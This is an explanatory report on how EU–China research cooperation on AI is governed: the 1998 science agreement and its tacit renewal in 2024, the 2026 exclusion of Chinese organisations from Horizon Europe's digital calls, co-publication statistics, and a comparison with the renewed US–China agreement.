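# EU–China research cooperation on AI under research-security rules

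## How research cooperation between the EU and China is organised

The European Union and China have cooperated in science under a formal agreement since 1998, but artificial intelligence (AI) is now among the fields where the EU restricts that cooperation most. In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put AI on a list of ten technology areas critical to the EU's economic security. A month later the EU and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described many risks from AI as international and best handled through cooperation between countries. The EU therefore treats AI both as a risk it shares with China and as a sensitive technology to protect, which raises the question of whether its scientists can work with Chinese scientists on making AI safe.

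As of late 2026, the EU and China still jointly fund some research on farming, food, climate and biodiversity. According to the EU Delegation to China, the EU's diplomatic mission in Beijing, the 1998 agreement remains in place after a tacit renewal in 2024, and the Joint Steering Committee that oversees it last met on 13 October 2026. *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026), by the Brussels research-policy news service Science|Business, reports that most projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research programme for 2021–2027, have been closed to Chinese organisations since the start of 2026. These include all research projects on digital topics, such as AI. The exclusion applies only to EU-funded projects. *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a European Think-tank Network on China study with authors from 22 countries, reports that universities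 across Europe still work with Chinese partners, especially in science and engineering.

### Who decides what

No single authority decides whether a European researcher may work with a Chinese one. Writing as the Commission's director for international research cooperation, Russo describes research in *The evolving dynamics of research and innovation engagement* as a competence that the EU shares with its member states. Under the EU treaties, a member state can run its own research programme on a subject even if the EU already has one.

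The Commission's influence comes mainly from its funding. It runs Horizon Europe, chooses which subjects to fund and sets the conditions for taking part. But only about one tenth of public research spending in the EU happens at EU level, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. National and regional governments provide the rest, through research councils and university budgets, and they can pay for joint work with China in fields that Horizon Europe has closed to it.

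National governments also license exports. EU law sets a common list of controlled goods, software and technical know-how, but each country's authority decides on applications. This is why, after trade talks in Beijing on 8–9 October 2026, the EU could only promise to work with member-state authorities on certain priority licences for China, according to *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

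Universities choose their own partners. In May 2024 the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security for governments, universities and research funders. A professor in Leuven with no grant beyond her salary does not need the Commission's approval to write a paper with a colleague in Beijing. She needs an export licence to send him controlled software, however, whoever funds the work. The Commission tries to bring national policies closer together through a knowledge network on China, according to its *Second biennial report on the implementation of the Global Approach* (2026). The European Think-tank Network on China found in June 2026 that EU governments still differed on how to put economic security policy into practice.

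The Commission's Chinese counterpart is the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), whose officials sit on the Joint Steering Committee. MOST pays the Chinese members of joint projects out of the national key R&D programme, according to *China and EU deepen intergovernmental sci-tech cooperation on climate change*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the country's main source of grants for basic research, which makes it a more natural partner than MOST for a European research council that wants a small joint project between two laboratories.

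Both bodies funded Chinese participants under Horizon 2020, the EU programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did too. The Commission now excludes that ministry's universities from the whole Horizon Europe work programme because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. The EU Delegation to China counts over 600 Chinese participations in Horizon 2020 across all fields, in more than 280 grant agreements.

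### How a Horizon Europe project works

Horizon Europe pays for research mostly through competitions. The Commission publishes a work programme that lists the subjects it will fund over a given period and groups them into calls with deadlines. Most of the large collaborative calls fall into six thematic clusters, such as Cluster 1 for health. Cluster 4, which covers digital technology, industry and space, includes most of the AI calls. The work programme for 2026 and 2027 is worth over €14 billion, according to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction* (2025). It includes a separate call of about €90 million for AI in science, and the Commission plans to spend at least €775 million more on that subject through other parts of the programme.

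Suppose that a Cluster 4 call asks for better ways to test whether AI assistants give hospital staff unsafe advice. A Dutch university, a Spanish research institute and a Norwegian software firm apply together as a consortium. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) requires at least three independent organisations from three different countries. One must come from an EU member state, and the other two from other member states or from associated countries such as Norway, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which have joined the programme by treaty. If the bid wins, all three become beneficiaries, which means they sign the grant agreement and claim their costs from the EU.

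A university in Shanghai that wants to contribute Chinese test questions to a Horizon Europe project would usually join as an associated partner, because China is not on the list of countries whose organisations can normally receive Horizon Europe money. An associated partner does part of the work but does not sign the grant agreement, cannot claim costs and does not count towards the minimum of three participants a project needs. The university would have to bring its own funds, for example from China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

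Whether a Chinese organisation can join a project depends on the project's type and which part of the programme it belongs to. A Research and Innovation Action (RIA) aims to produce new knowledge or find out whether a new technology is feasible, and may go as far as testing a small prototype in a laboratory. An Innovation Action (IA) aims at new or improved products and may include pilots, large-scale validation and the first steps to market. For example, working out which questions expose unsafe advice from an AI system would be an RIA, while building a testing product and trying it out in twenty hospitals would be an IA.

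Chinese organisations have been excluded from Innovation Actions since 2023 and from Cluster 4 Research and Innovation Actions since 2026, whether or not they receive funding. The invented project's focus on safety would not exempt it by default, because the rule applies to parts of the programme and types of project. The Commission can grant exceptions case by case. The rule covers organisations, so it does not bar a Chinese citizen employed by the Dutch university from working on the project.

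The two research programmes funded jointly by the EU and China stop at level 4 of the Commission's nine-step scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs), the level at which researchers have validated a technology in a laboratory. At TRL 1 they have observed the basic principles, and at TRL 3 they have an experimental proof of concept. At TRL 7 a prototype works in its real setting, and at TRL 9 the finished system is in use.

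The TRL scale does not fit software well. A new battery has to go through pilot production before it reaches the market, but a set of test questions for a chatbot can move from a laboratory to a hospital unchanged. Whether a method for testing AI stays within TRL 4 may therefore depend more on where the team tries it out than on the method itself.

### Research security, dual-use and AI safety

Research security means measures against the unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference and the misuse of research. The European Commission is particularly concerned about what it calls technology leakage, the loss of critical knowledge through academic cooperation, and AI is among the technologies whose risks it is assessing with the member states. A typical measure is a check before signing a contract. For example, a university planning a joint doctoral programme in computer vision might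 first find out who funds the partner laboratory, then decide which unpublished code the visiting students may use.

Dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, software that finds diseased plants in drone footage can be trained on different images to find vehicles. Horizon Europe only accepts projects that focus exclusively on civil applications, but this condition applies to the consortium's aims and cannot prevent readers from using the published results for military purposes.

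Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, testable and hard to misuse, rather than more capable. For example, a team might send a chatbot thousands of disguised requests for help making a dangerous pathogen, record which ones succeed, and train the model to refuse them.

The definitions of safety research and dual-use research overlap, which causes much of the difficulty in EU–China work on AI safety. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, researchers have to build realistic attack tasks, and an attacker can learn from their results which models and instructions work. A statistical method for estimating how often a model makes mistakes is much less useful to an adversary. The category "AI safety" is therefore too broad to determine whether a joint project is a security risk, and assessors have to look at what the partners would exchange.

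### How much the two sides publish together

Co-authored papers are the usual measure of research cooperation, because databases record each author's institution. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, found nearly 37,000 English-language AI papers that European and Chinese researchers wrote together between 2017 and 2022. Over those years, their share of Europe's output doubled, while their share of China's English-language AI research grew more slowly.

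"Europe" in that count includes the United Kingdom, which has left the EU and accounts for almost half of the papers. In 2021, 21 percent of all British AI papers had a Chinese co-author. Without the British papers, a little over 3,000 a year remain. This is a rough estimate of the EU's total, because some of the British papers also have EU authors and some of the remaining ones may come from other non-EU countries.

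Reconnect China, an EU-funded research project, found that Europe had overtaken the United States as China's biggest partner in AI, machine learning and big data, and that joint papers in these fields grew by more than 1,000 percent from 2011 to 2022. About 44 percent of them were with the UK, according to Science|Business' *Europe overtakes US as biggest artificial intelligence research partner with China* (2023). Nine of the ten universities with the most joint papers were British, and the only one in the EU, Delft University of Technology, ranked ninth.

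China also ranks ahead of the United States as an AI research partner for the EU. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reported for the data company Digital Science that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the EU, the UK and the US, based on data from 2000 to 2024. The ranking does not show how large China's lead is, and the data come from the company's own database. Still, the result is awkward for EU policy, which is most cautious about the country its AI researchers publish with most.

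Part of the growth comes from China producing far more AI research than it used to. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers at under 5 percent in 2000 and nearly 36 percent in 2025. The combined share of the US and the EU fell from over 57 percent to less than 25 percent. The study splits credit for each joint paper between the countries involved, so no paper is counted twice. Even if European researchers picked their co-authors at random, they would now have many more Chinese ones than in 2000.

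The detailed European counts are also getting old. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then split into rival networks from 2022. The MERICS count covers 2017 to 2022, almost all of it within the peak, so its yearly average may well be higher than the number of joint papers published each year now.

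Counts of joint papers leave out shared data, visits and unpublished contract work. MERICS counted only papers in English. According to *Report on the results of the research cluster on EU-China research cooperation*, by Brugner, Szüdi and colleagues, Reconnect China's main dataset covers joint papers by universities and other higher education institutions in the Web of Science database. Papers from company laboratories therefore appear only if a university on each side also took part. The two projects also defined the field differently, since Reconnect China included big data. Such counts go by authors' affiliations, so a researcher with posts in both Delft and Beijing can produce an "international" paper alone, and papers that a Chinese doctoral student in Delft writes only with Dutch colleagues are not counted.

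Funding data is also incomplete, because many papers do not name a funder. Among those that do, MERICS found that China's government was by far the most common funder. This suggests that much of the joint work never depended on Horizon Europe, and that the 2026 exclusion will not end it.

According to Table.Media's *EU researchers are increasingly publishing on tech topics with China* (2024), 65 percent of the joint papers on technology were in applied sciences, whereas the EU now wants to concentrate its cooperation with China on basic research. None of these figures gives the amount of joint work on AI safety, because the totals count a paper on recognising faces in a crowd the same way as one on stopping a model from revealing personal data. Journals also publish many papers a year or more after the work is done, so even counts running to 2025 mostly reflect projects that began well before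 the exclusion.

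## The 1998 science and technology agreement and its renewal in 2024

The 1998 science and technology agreement covers only cooperation that the EU and the Chinese government themselves organise or support. It sets the general terms, puts named officials in charge and settles who owns the results.

### What the treaty requires

EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate in June 1998, and the two sides signed the agreement on 22 December, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (1999). As Russo recalls, the predominant idea at the time was that building up China's economy and science through cooperation would bring the country closer to the EU. The agreement entered into force on 14 December 1999, according to the EU's summary in EU Monitor's *Besluit 2000/16*.

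The *Agreement for scientific and technological cooperation* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2000) has eleven articles and an annex on intellectual property. Its purpose is to encourage and facilitate cooperation in fields where both sides do research. Article 3 sets out four principles: mutual benefit, reciprocal access to each other's research activities, timely exchange of information and appropriate protection of intellectual property. Mutual benefit means "an overall balance of advantages", so one side can gain more from a particular project as long as the relationship as a whole is balanced.

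The agreement does not name AI or any other field. Article 4 covers the subjects in the collaborative part of the EU's research programme and similar work in China, so AI research falls within it despite the 2026 exclusion.

Under the agreement, Chinese organisations may take part in EU projects, and European organisations in Chinese ones. The two sides can also pool existing projects, share equipment, exchange scientists, hold joint workshops and inform each other about relevant laws and programmes. A two-week visit by Chinese AI-testing specialists to a Paris laboratory could count as cooperation, and so could a seminar where officials compare their rules on sharing research data.

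The agreement imposes only weak duties and does not guarantee anyone a place in a project. Each side must foster participation "to the fullest extent practicable", with the aim of offering comparable opportunities, but only within its own laws, regulations and policies. A Chinese university must therefore meet the EU's rules to join an EU project, and European universities are likewise subject to China's rules when joining Chinese projects.

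The agreement does not provide money either. Under Article 7, cooperation depends on the funds each side has available, and participants' costs may not lead to any transfer of funds from one side to the other. If one side gives grants to the other's researchers, the grants are exempt from tax and customs duties.

China could argue that excluding its organisations from AI projects breaks the principle of reciprocal access. The argument would be hard to win, because the duty to foster participation is subject to each side's own policies. The two sides also settle disputes about the treaty by mutual agreement, so no court or arbitrator could hear the argument.

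### Who owns the results

The annex on intellectual property is the most detailed part of the treaty. It applies only to "joint research", meaning work that the two sides or their research agencies have designated as such in writing. A paper that a professor in Leuven and a colleague in Beijing write on their own initiative does not qualify.

If a Dutch university and a Shanghai university have an approved joint project to write test questions that check whether AI assistants give unsafe medical advice, the annex requires them to draw up a technology management plan. This is a contract on who owns the results, who may use them and how the partners will publish them. It must also take account of any export-controlled data and the rights of visiting researchers. The funding agency must approve the plan before the partners sign their research contracts.

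If the plan does not cover a result and the partners cannot agree, they own it jointly, and each may exploit it commercially anywhere in the world. This rule does little harm when the result is a set of test questions that the partners intend to publish anyway. It is much less suitable for prompts that reliably make a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin, because either partner could turn the prompts into a product.

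Partners can keep such material confidential by marking it as undisclosed, preferably in the plan. The receiving side may still share it, under a confidentiality agreement, with its own staff and with other government departments or agencies authorised for the project. Each side only has to "endeavour" to keep control of what it receives, and to inform the other if it expects to fail. The treaty provides for no inspections or penalties, so a laboratory with dangerous test data would need to put stronger terms in its own contract or withhold the data.

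### Why nobody had to vote in 2024

The agreement runs for five years at a time. Article 11 provides for renewal "by common agreement between the Parties (tacit renewal)", after an evaluation in the second-to-last year of each period. Tacit renewal means that if neither side objects, the treaty continues unchanged for another five years without a new signature.

EU ministers approved this clause with the rest of the treaty in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 2 December 1999* (2000), so there was nothing new to vote on in 2024, and the Chinese government had no new text to approve.

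The EU's science agreement with Ukraine also provides for renewal by mutual agreement, but EU ministers adopted a separate decision to extend it in 2025, according to the European Parliament (2025). The latest renewal of the agreement with India also went through a formal procedure, according to the Council of the EU's *Information concerning the entry into force of the renewal of the Agreement* (2026). If the treaty with China had needed such a decision, some governments might have asked for changes or blocked the renewal.

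The 2024 renewal is weak evidence that either side was satisfied with the treaty. The two sides' evaluation was due between December 2022 and December 2023, when the Commission was already restricting Chinese participation in Horizon Europe and complaining that the relationship was unbalanced. The treaty does not require them to publish it.

A dissatisfied Commission had two other options under the treaty. It could seek an amendment, which needs China's consent, or terminate the treaty with only six months' written notice. Termination would have been a public break with China for little practical gain, since the EU can already restrict access through its own rules and existing projects would have continued under the arrangements already made.

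Five-year terms starting in December 1999 imply renewals in 2004, 2009, 2014, 2019 and 2024. The EU's summary confirms the 2014 renewal, and the EU Delegation to China confirms the 2024 one. Before the 2009 renewal, leaders at an EU–China summit agreed to assess their cooperation as a first step, according to *Stronger EU-China research collaboration agreed at highest level*, a news item from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. Horvat and Lundin (2008) delivered the final report, *Review of the Science and Technology Cooperation*, in October 2008, within the second-to-last year of the period, as the treaty requires.

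Newsfood's repost of the same news item, *Stronger EU-China research collaboration agreed at highest level*, gives December 2008 as the expiry date, which would be right if the five-year terms ran from the signature. The renewals in 2014 and 2024 fit only if the terms run from the entry into force, which puts the next expiry date in December 2029. The next evaluation is due between December 2027 and December 2028, a period that falls mostly in the first year of the research programme that will follow Horizon Europe.

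*China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, July 2026) reported a joint research agreement for 2025–2027. That agreement is separate from the 2024 renewal and covers funding for projects on farming and climate.

### What the Joint Steering Committee does

The Commission and MOST send an equal number of officials to the Joint Steering Committee. The committee names priority fields for the following year, suggests which existing projects the two sides could pool, and reports annually to the body that oversees the 1985 EU–China trade agreement, but it does not award grants.

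The committee is generally supposed to meet every year, alternating between Europe and China, but it has met far less often. The 15th meeting took place by video in May 2022, the 16th in Brussels in late November 2024 and the 17th in Beijing on 13 October 2026. The Brussels meeting was the first in person since 2018, according to Science Business' *EU and China remain stalled on science and innovation roadmap* (2024). It took place about two weeks before the treaty's renewal date.

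Russo, the Commission's co-chair in 2022, chaired the October 2026 meeting with Zhu Xuehua, who heads MOST's international cooperation department. Securities Times' *中欧科技合作指导委员会第17次会议在京召开*, which relays the ministry's statement, lists joint research programmes, cooperation between institutions, exchanges of researchers, science policy and next steps. The EU Delegation to China gives a similar list and adds that the officials discussed research values, China's priorities under its new five-year plan and the EU's next research programme.

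Neither account mentions AI, which suggests that the two sides reached no agreement on AI that they wanted to announce. The subject may still have come up, because both accounts are short and a discussion of China's science priorities could easily have included it.

The joint roadmap is also absent from the accounts, although it had been a main topic in 2022 and 2024. Researcher mobility and research values, both among the roadmap's subjects, were on the agenda. Talks on the roadmap as a whole may have continued elsewhere or slowed.

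### How the joint roadmap stalled

At their summit in July 2018, the EU and China agreed to explore a roadmap for more cooperation on basic research, frontier science and major social problems, according to the European Commission (2021). By the time talks started in 2019, the Commission wanted the roadmap to set conditions for any cooperation. The EU had just described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, and Russo writes that the Commission had come to see the research relationship as fundamentally unbalanced.

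In May 2021 the Commission turned this into general policy with its Global Approach, a strategy for research cooperation with countries outside the EU. According to the passage reproduced in the EU Monitor's *Global Approach to Research and Innovation* (2021), the Commission would negotiate roadmaps with countries that have a strong research base. Each roadmap would set out conditions, milestones and deadlines. The roadmaps would not be legally binding, but the EU would continue or expand cooperation only if there was concrete progress.

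The 1998 treaty lists reciprocal access as a principle but sets no consequence if one side fails to provide it. Under the Global Approach, Chinese organisations can lose their place in EU projects if progress on the roadmap is slow, although China never agreed to this condition.

By late 2024 the EU and China had an "agreement on paper" on the research part of the roadmap, a Commission spokesperson told Science Business. That part covers open science, research ethics, researcher mobility and gender equality. They had still not agreed on innovation, where the EU wants better terms for European companies in China. Its complaints concern intellectual property, technical standards, government procurement and the tests a product must pass before sale.

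Russo supports the complaint about intellectual property with a 2023 survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, in which 45 percent of respondents called China's enforcement of its intellectual property laws inadequate. The survey measures the opinions of European businesses, so it is weak evidence of whether university laboratories lose their ideas to Chinese partners. She also reports that China had restricted European researchers' access to important databases, including China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large collection of Chinese academic papers. That complaint matters more for research, and it shows why the Commission insists that China must also carry out the agreed conditions.

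The dispute also covers access to Chinese research programmes. The treaty provides for European participation in Chinese projects, in line with Chinese rules, and for Chinese participation in European ones. The Commission argues that it kept its own programmes open for years while China offered less in return, and Russo calls this position "no longer tenable". The database example supports her, but she gives no figures on how many European teams apply to Chinese programmes or how many China turns away.

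For AI, the most practical open question may be how China's data security rules would affect data sharing across borders, which the EU asked China to explain at the Brussels meeting. Under a 2021 law, data that China classes as "important" may need security clearance before leaving the country. The law could stop a hospital in Shanghai from giving European partners its records of conversations between patients and a chatbot, even if the EU welcomed the project.

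China's public account of the talks differs in emphasis from the EU's. Before the 2022 meeting, the European Commission's *EU and China to hold the 15th Joint Steering Committee Meeting* (2022) described the roadmap as a way to rebalance cooperation and create a level playing field. *The 15th Meeting of the China-EU Joint Steering Committee* (2022), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, reports only that delegates discussed the progress of "consultations" on the roadmap. It does not mention reciprocity or intellectual property.

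Zhang Guangjun, then a vice minister, instead urged both sides to take a long-term view and to "focus on the original purpose of scientific research". He proposed a joint green initiative on climate change. His remark may have been a polite objection to attaching market access to science, though the statement does not make this explicit. Russo argues that the talks were slow because a government seeking technological self-reliance has little interest in opening up, and both explanations could be true.

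Science officials may find some of these disputes hard to resolve because other ministries usually handle procurement and product standards. The two sides also discuss intellectual property in a working group attached to their trade talks, The Brussels Times reported in October 2026.

The rules on open science and researcher mobility in the roadmap's research part would help two laboratories that want to compare safety tests of the same AI model. The procurement rules in its innovation part would not affect them much. One could therefore argue that the EU should apply the finished research part now and keep the innovation part as a condition for work close to the market. The Commission says it needs agreement on all the conditions and their effective implementation. Splitting the package would also remove some of China's incentive to make progress on the part that European companies care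 about.

Even a complete roadmap might not reopen AI projects to Chinese organisations. The EU Delegation to China attributes the limits on innovation projects to the lack of reciprocity. But when the Commission prepared its wider limits for 2026, it also cited the risk that knowledge would reach China's military, and promises about procurement or patents would not remove that risk.

### How the United States changed its own agreement

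The United States also had an old treaty and new worries about sensitive technology, but it took the opposite approach. It signed its science agreement with China in 1979, their first major deal after establishing diplomatic relations. They usually renewed it every five years, most recently in 2018. As opinion in the US divided, they agreed to only two six-month extensions, in August 2023 and February 2024, according to Yicai Global's *China, US Renew Science Pact for Another Five Years*. The agreement lapsed in August 2024.

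On 13 December 2024, one day before the EU's treaty was due to renew itself, US and Chinese officials signed a protocol amending their agreement and extending it for five years. They backdated it to 27 August, so there is formally no gap. Citing a State Department statement, Hammer (2024), in *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations*, reports that the new version covers basic research, adds security safeguards, and does not cover critical or emerging technologies. AI is on the US government's list of such technologies.

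The US renewal faced a political fight that the EU avoided. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the December signing an attempt to tie the hands of the incoming Trump administration. Chinese researchers welcomed the renewal, and one told Nature that they were relieved. China's foreign ministry also praised it, according to the Global Times, although the renewed agreement left out the fields where China most wants to advance.

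The EU changed its funding rules in late 2025 but left its treaty with China unchanged (The Next Web, 2026). The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank, argued in *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025) that the draft rules would fundamentally reshape the framework of EU–China scientific cooperation. This is true of who can join projects, but the legal framework did not change, and the treaty still covers AI.

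Both methods lead to much the same refusal for a company that wants public money to develop an AI product with a Chinese partner. The methods differ most for research that a government might later want to allow, such as joint work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The American text excludes such work from the agreement as long as AI counts as a critical technology. To pursue it, the two governments would have to negotiate new wording or cooperate outside the agreement. In the EU, the restriction comes from a Commission funding decision, which the Commission can relax without China's consent.

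That flexibility lets the Commission tighten the rules just as easily, so a team planning a four-year project cannot be sure that the next work programme will treat its Chinese partner the same way. The EU also still has the 1998 confidentiality rules, while the US added safeguards when it renegotiated its own agreement. European laboratories therefore depend on export controls, grant conditions and their own contracts to protect sensitive results.

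Under the treaty, the Joint Steering Committee could still name AI testing as a priority field for the coming year, and the two sides could then hold a workshop or exchange a few scientists without a Horizon Europe grant. Some Chinese experts would like more cooperation on AI, though not necessarily on safety. Jian Junbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times in July 2026 that AI was a promising field for China–EU cooperation, and named farming, finance, manufacturing and healthcare. These are mostly economic uses of AI, the kind of work the EU is least willing to share.

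## The exclusion of Chinese organisations from Horizon Europe's AI calls

The 1998 treaty leaves each side free to apply its own rules. For EU-funded projects, these come from Regulation 2021/695, which set up Horizon Europe in April 2021. By default, any organisation in the world may join a project, with or without EU money, if it meets the conditions in the regulation and in the call. The Commission therefore needs a legal ground each time it wants to keep Chinese organisations out, and Article 22 provides two.

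### What Article 22 permits

Under Article 22(5), the Commission may limit projects related to the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security to organisations from member states, or from member states and certain other countries. "For duly justified and exceptional reasons", it may also exclude a company in an eligible country because a government or company in a non-eligible country controls it. According to the Commission's online overview *Research Security*, the Commission restricts participation in this way only in a limited number of cases.

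Article 22(6) has a lower threshold, because the Commission does not have to show that the project affects EU security. The Commission may add eligibility criteria to a work programme, where appropriate and duly justified, to reflect a policy requirement or the nature of the project. The criteria can concern the number of participants, their type and the country where they are established. Article 22(6) does not mention ownership, which probably explains why the Commission relies on Article 22(5) when it wants to exclude subsidiaries.

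Suppose a Shanghai robotics company owns a software laboratory in Munich that is registered as a German company. If the Commission uses Article 22(6) to exclude organisations established in China, the parent cannot take part but the laboratory can. An ownership condition under Article 22(5) can exclude both.

Article 40 gives the Commission a milder option than exclusion. Where justified, the Commission can object when project members want to transfer ownership of their results or grant an exclusive licence. A Chinese university could then take part in the research while the EU kept a say over who gets the patents, but Article 40 does not control what the university's staff learn during the project.

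### From single calls to a general rule

When Horizon Europe began in 2021, the Commission restricted access call by call. Restrictions under Article 22(5) apply to every country not on the call's list, so they can exclude close partners too. For example, the European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) includes several quantum computing grants open only to organisations from the EU, the European Economic Area and Israel, which excludes British and Swiss laboratories even though both countries belong to the programme.

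In 2023 the Commission barred Chinese organisations from Innovation Actions on all subjects because talks on the joint roadmap had stalled over the conditions for innovation. Chinese organisations could still join most Research and Innovation Actions, usually as associated partners that funded their own participation.

In autumn 2025 Science|Business obtained a draft work programme that went much further, excluding Chinese organisations from Clusters 1 (health), 3 (civil security) and 4 (digital technology, industry and space). Science|Business estimated that this would remove China from half of Horizon Europe. The Commission adopted the work programme for 2026 and 2027 on 11 December 2025.

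Under the new rule, a Chinese organisation can join a Research and Innovation Action only if the work programme allows it. Before 2026, it could join unless the call excluded it. The rule on Innovation Actions stayed the same, according to UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*, which reports on a Commission briefing. UKRO advises British universities on EU research funding.

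Both rules are in the General Annexes, which set conditions for all ordinary calls in the work programme. A later version, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes*, is dated 18 May 2026 and does not mention an adoption decision. A companion text of the same date, the Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 14. Horizontal Activities* (2026), has a disclaimer that the Commission has not adopted or endorsed it, so the May annexes are best treated as a draft too. In its notice *Horizon Europe 2026–27 Work Programmes*, Euresearch, the Swiss advisory office for EU research funding, expected the Commission to adopt the amendments in September 2026. The December version applies until the Commission adopts them.

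The draft seems to change little for Chinese organisations. The open areas are the same as in UKRO's summary of the December rules, except that the May version adds a set of biodiversity calls worth about €229 million. The same package contains about €193 million of "bridging actions", which include calls on self-driving vehicles, AI for the energy system and ways of scaling up advanced AI models. The Commission did not add these to the open areas, so if it adopts the package unchanged, Chinese organisations will not gain access to any additional AI research.

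### Who counts as Chinese

Eligibility depends mainly on where an organisation is legally established. Under this test, a European university's campus in China would count as Chinese if it were a Chinese legal entity, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counts as German.

For Innovation Actions and closed Research and Innovation Actions, the bar covers participation "in any capacity". The Shanghai university in the hypothetical hospital project could not write test questions as an unfunded associated partner, translate them as a paid subcontractor, lend the consortium its data for free, or receive one of the small grants that some consortia pass on to outside organisations. It could still read and criticise the published results.

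This wording closes the route that Chinese organisations had mostly used. Before 2026, many could not get EU money but could still share in a project's meetings, data and unpublished work. Losing these probably matters more to them than losing grants they could rarely get.

The Commission can write into a particular Research and Innovation Action call that Chinese organisations are eligible. It can also grant exceptions case by case "for justified reasons", for both types of action. The annexes do not specify which reasons would count, so a consortium that wants a Chinese partner in a safety project has to prepare its bid without knowing whether the Commission will agree.

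A company in the EU or an associated country also cannot join certain Innovation Actions if China, or an organisation established there, directly or indirectly controls it. This condition applies only in the ten technology areas that the Commission named as critical in October 2023, and only where the call states it. Press reports suggest a broader restriction. TechRider's *Colaborarea științifică UE-China este tot mai încordată*, a Romanian summary of a report in Nature, said that applicants in sensitive fields must show that China controls none of the organisations involved.

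The annexes refer applicants to separate Commission guidance on how to meet ownership conditions. The test in EU funding rules is usually whether an owner can exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other firms. A Shanghai fund that owned 60 percent of the Norwegian software firm in the hospital project would clearly have such influence. If it owned 15 percent, its influence might depend on its other rights, such as a veto over the budget.

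The Commission applies a stricter rule to public universities that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs or supervises. These are currently the seven known as the Seven Sons of National Defence because of their ties to the defence industry. They cannot join any project under any part of the work programme, and unlike the general bar, this rule allows no exceptions.

Companies that the Commission considers high-risk suppliers of mobile network equipment also cannot take part in projects that it marks as sensitive for European communication networks. The same restriction applies to any company they own or control, wherever it is based. This could affect, for example, an AI project on software that manages traffic in a mobile network.

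### What stays open

Nothing in Clusters 1, 3 and 4 is on the list of open areas. In the other clusters, the Commission decided by "destination", a group of calls with a shared aim. All three destinations in Cluster 2 are open: democracy and governance, cultural heritage, and social and economic change. In Cluster 5, which covers climate, energy and transport, only climate science is open. Cluster 6 has six open destinations, mostly on food, farming, water and nature.

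Chinese organisations can also join research projects under several smaller headings, including the EU's "missions" on soil, oceans and adaptation to climate change; calls that help countries with weaker research systems; and the New European Bauhaus, a programme on sustainable neighbourhoods. The jointly funded programmes on farming and climate, whose renewal Dang reported, cover subjects that remain open.

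Chinese organisations can still join some projects that use AI, because the Commission sorted projects by destination. One open destination in Cluster 6 covers environmental observation and digital solutions for the EU's climate and environmental policy. Under it, a Chinese institute could probably help a European consortium train software to detect water pollution in satellite images. A study of how governments use AI to make decisions about citizens might fit under democracy and governance in Cluster 2.

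The limits on Chinese participation depend more on which part of Horizon Europe funds the work than on how sensitive the work is. Under the AI in Science call, the Commission set aside €12.8 million for a network on AI in agriculture and environmental pollution. The call is outside the areas open to Chinese organisations, so a Chinese soil laboratory that can join a soil project in Cluster 6 cannot join this network, even to do the same work with the same data.

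The general bar on Chinese organisations does not mention Coordination and Support Actions, which fund activities such as networking, conferences and work on standards. Organisations from non-associated countries may join these actions as associated partners unless the call excludes them. A Chinese standards institute could therefore join a European network on reporting AI failures, if there were a call for one and the Commission had not restricted it. The Commission does restrict some calls, including one for a Cluster 1 coordination action on "artificial general intelligence" for healthcare, which is open only to the EU, the EEA and associated countries.

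### Who may join the AI calls

The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 7. Digital, Industry and Space* (2025) gives the titles and types of several Cluster 4 calls on safe, secure or trustworthy AI. The European Research Council's list shows which of these calls have extra limits under Article 22(5).

| Call | Type | Final technology readiness level | Who may join | Chinese organisations |
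|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and computationally efficient frontier AI (2027) | Research and Innovation Action | 4 | EU, EEA and positively assessed associated countries | No |
| AI agents for real-world applications (2026) | Research and Innovation Action | 5 | EU, EEA and positively assessed associated countries | No |
| Security, privacy and robustness of AI models, "SecureAI" | Innovation Action | Not given | EU, EEA and all associated countries | No |
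| International cooperation in AI (2027) | Innovation Action | Not given | General rules | No |
| Doctoral networks for AI in science (2026) | Training and mobility | Not given | General rules | As unfunded partners, except the Seven Sons |

The first call is the closest to technical AI safety research. It is part of the EU Frontier AI Initiative and is for advanced AI systems that are safe and need less computing power. Both the general rule for Cluster 4 and the call's own list of eligible countries exclude Chinese organisations, so an exception to the general rule would not be enough to let a Chinese laboratory in. The list also excludes American laboratories, since the United States is not associated to Horizon Europe.

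Projects in this call are expected to reach technology readiness level 4, the same level at which the jointly funded EU–China programmes stop. The Commission therefore cannot justify this restriction only by how close the work is to the market, and the subject, advanced AI, must also have been a reason.

SecureAI covers work on protecting AI models against attacks and making them more robust. It is an Innovation Action in Cluster 3, so the general bar on Chinese organisations applies. Its own conditions admit all associated countries, whereas the frontier AI call admits only those the Commission has positively assessed. An Egyptian university could join SecureAI by default, but a Chinese university could not, even if it had better results on the same problem.

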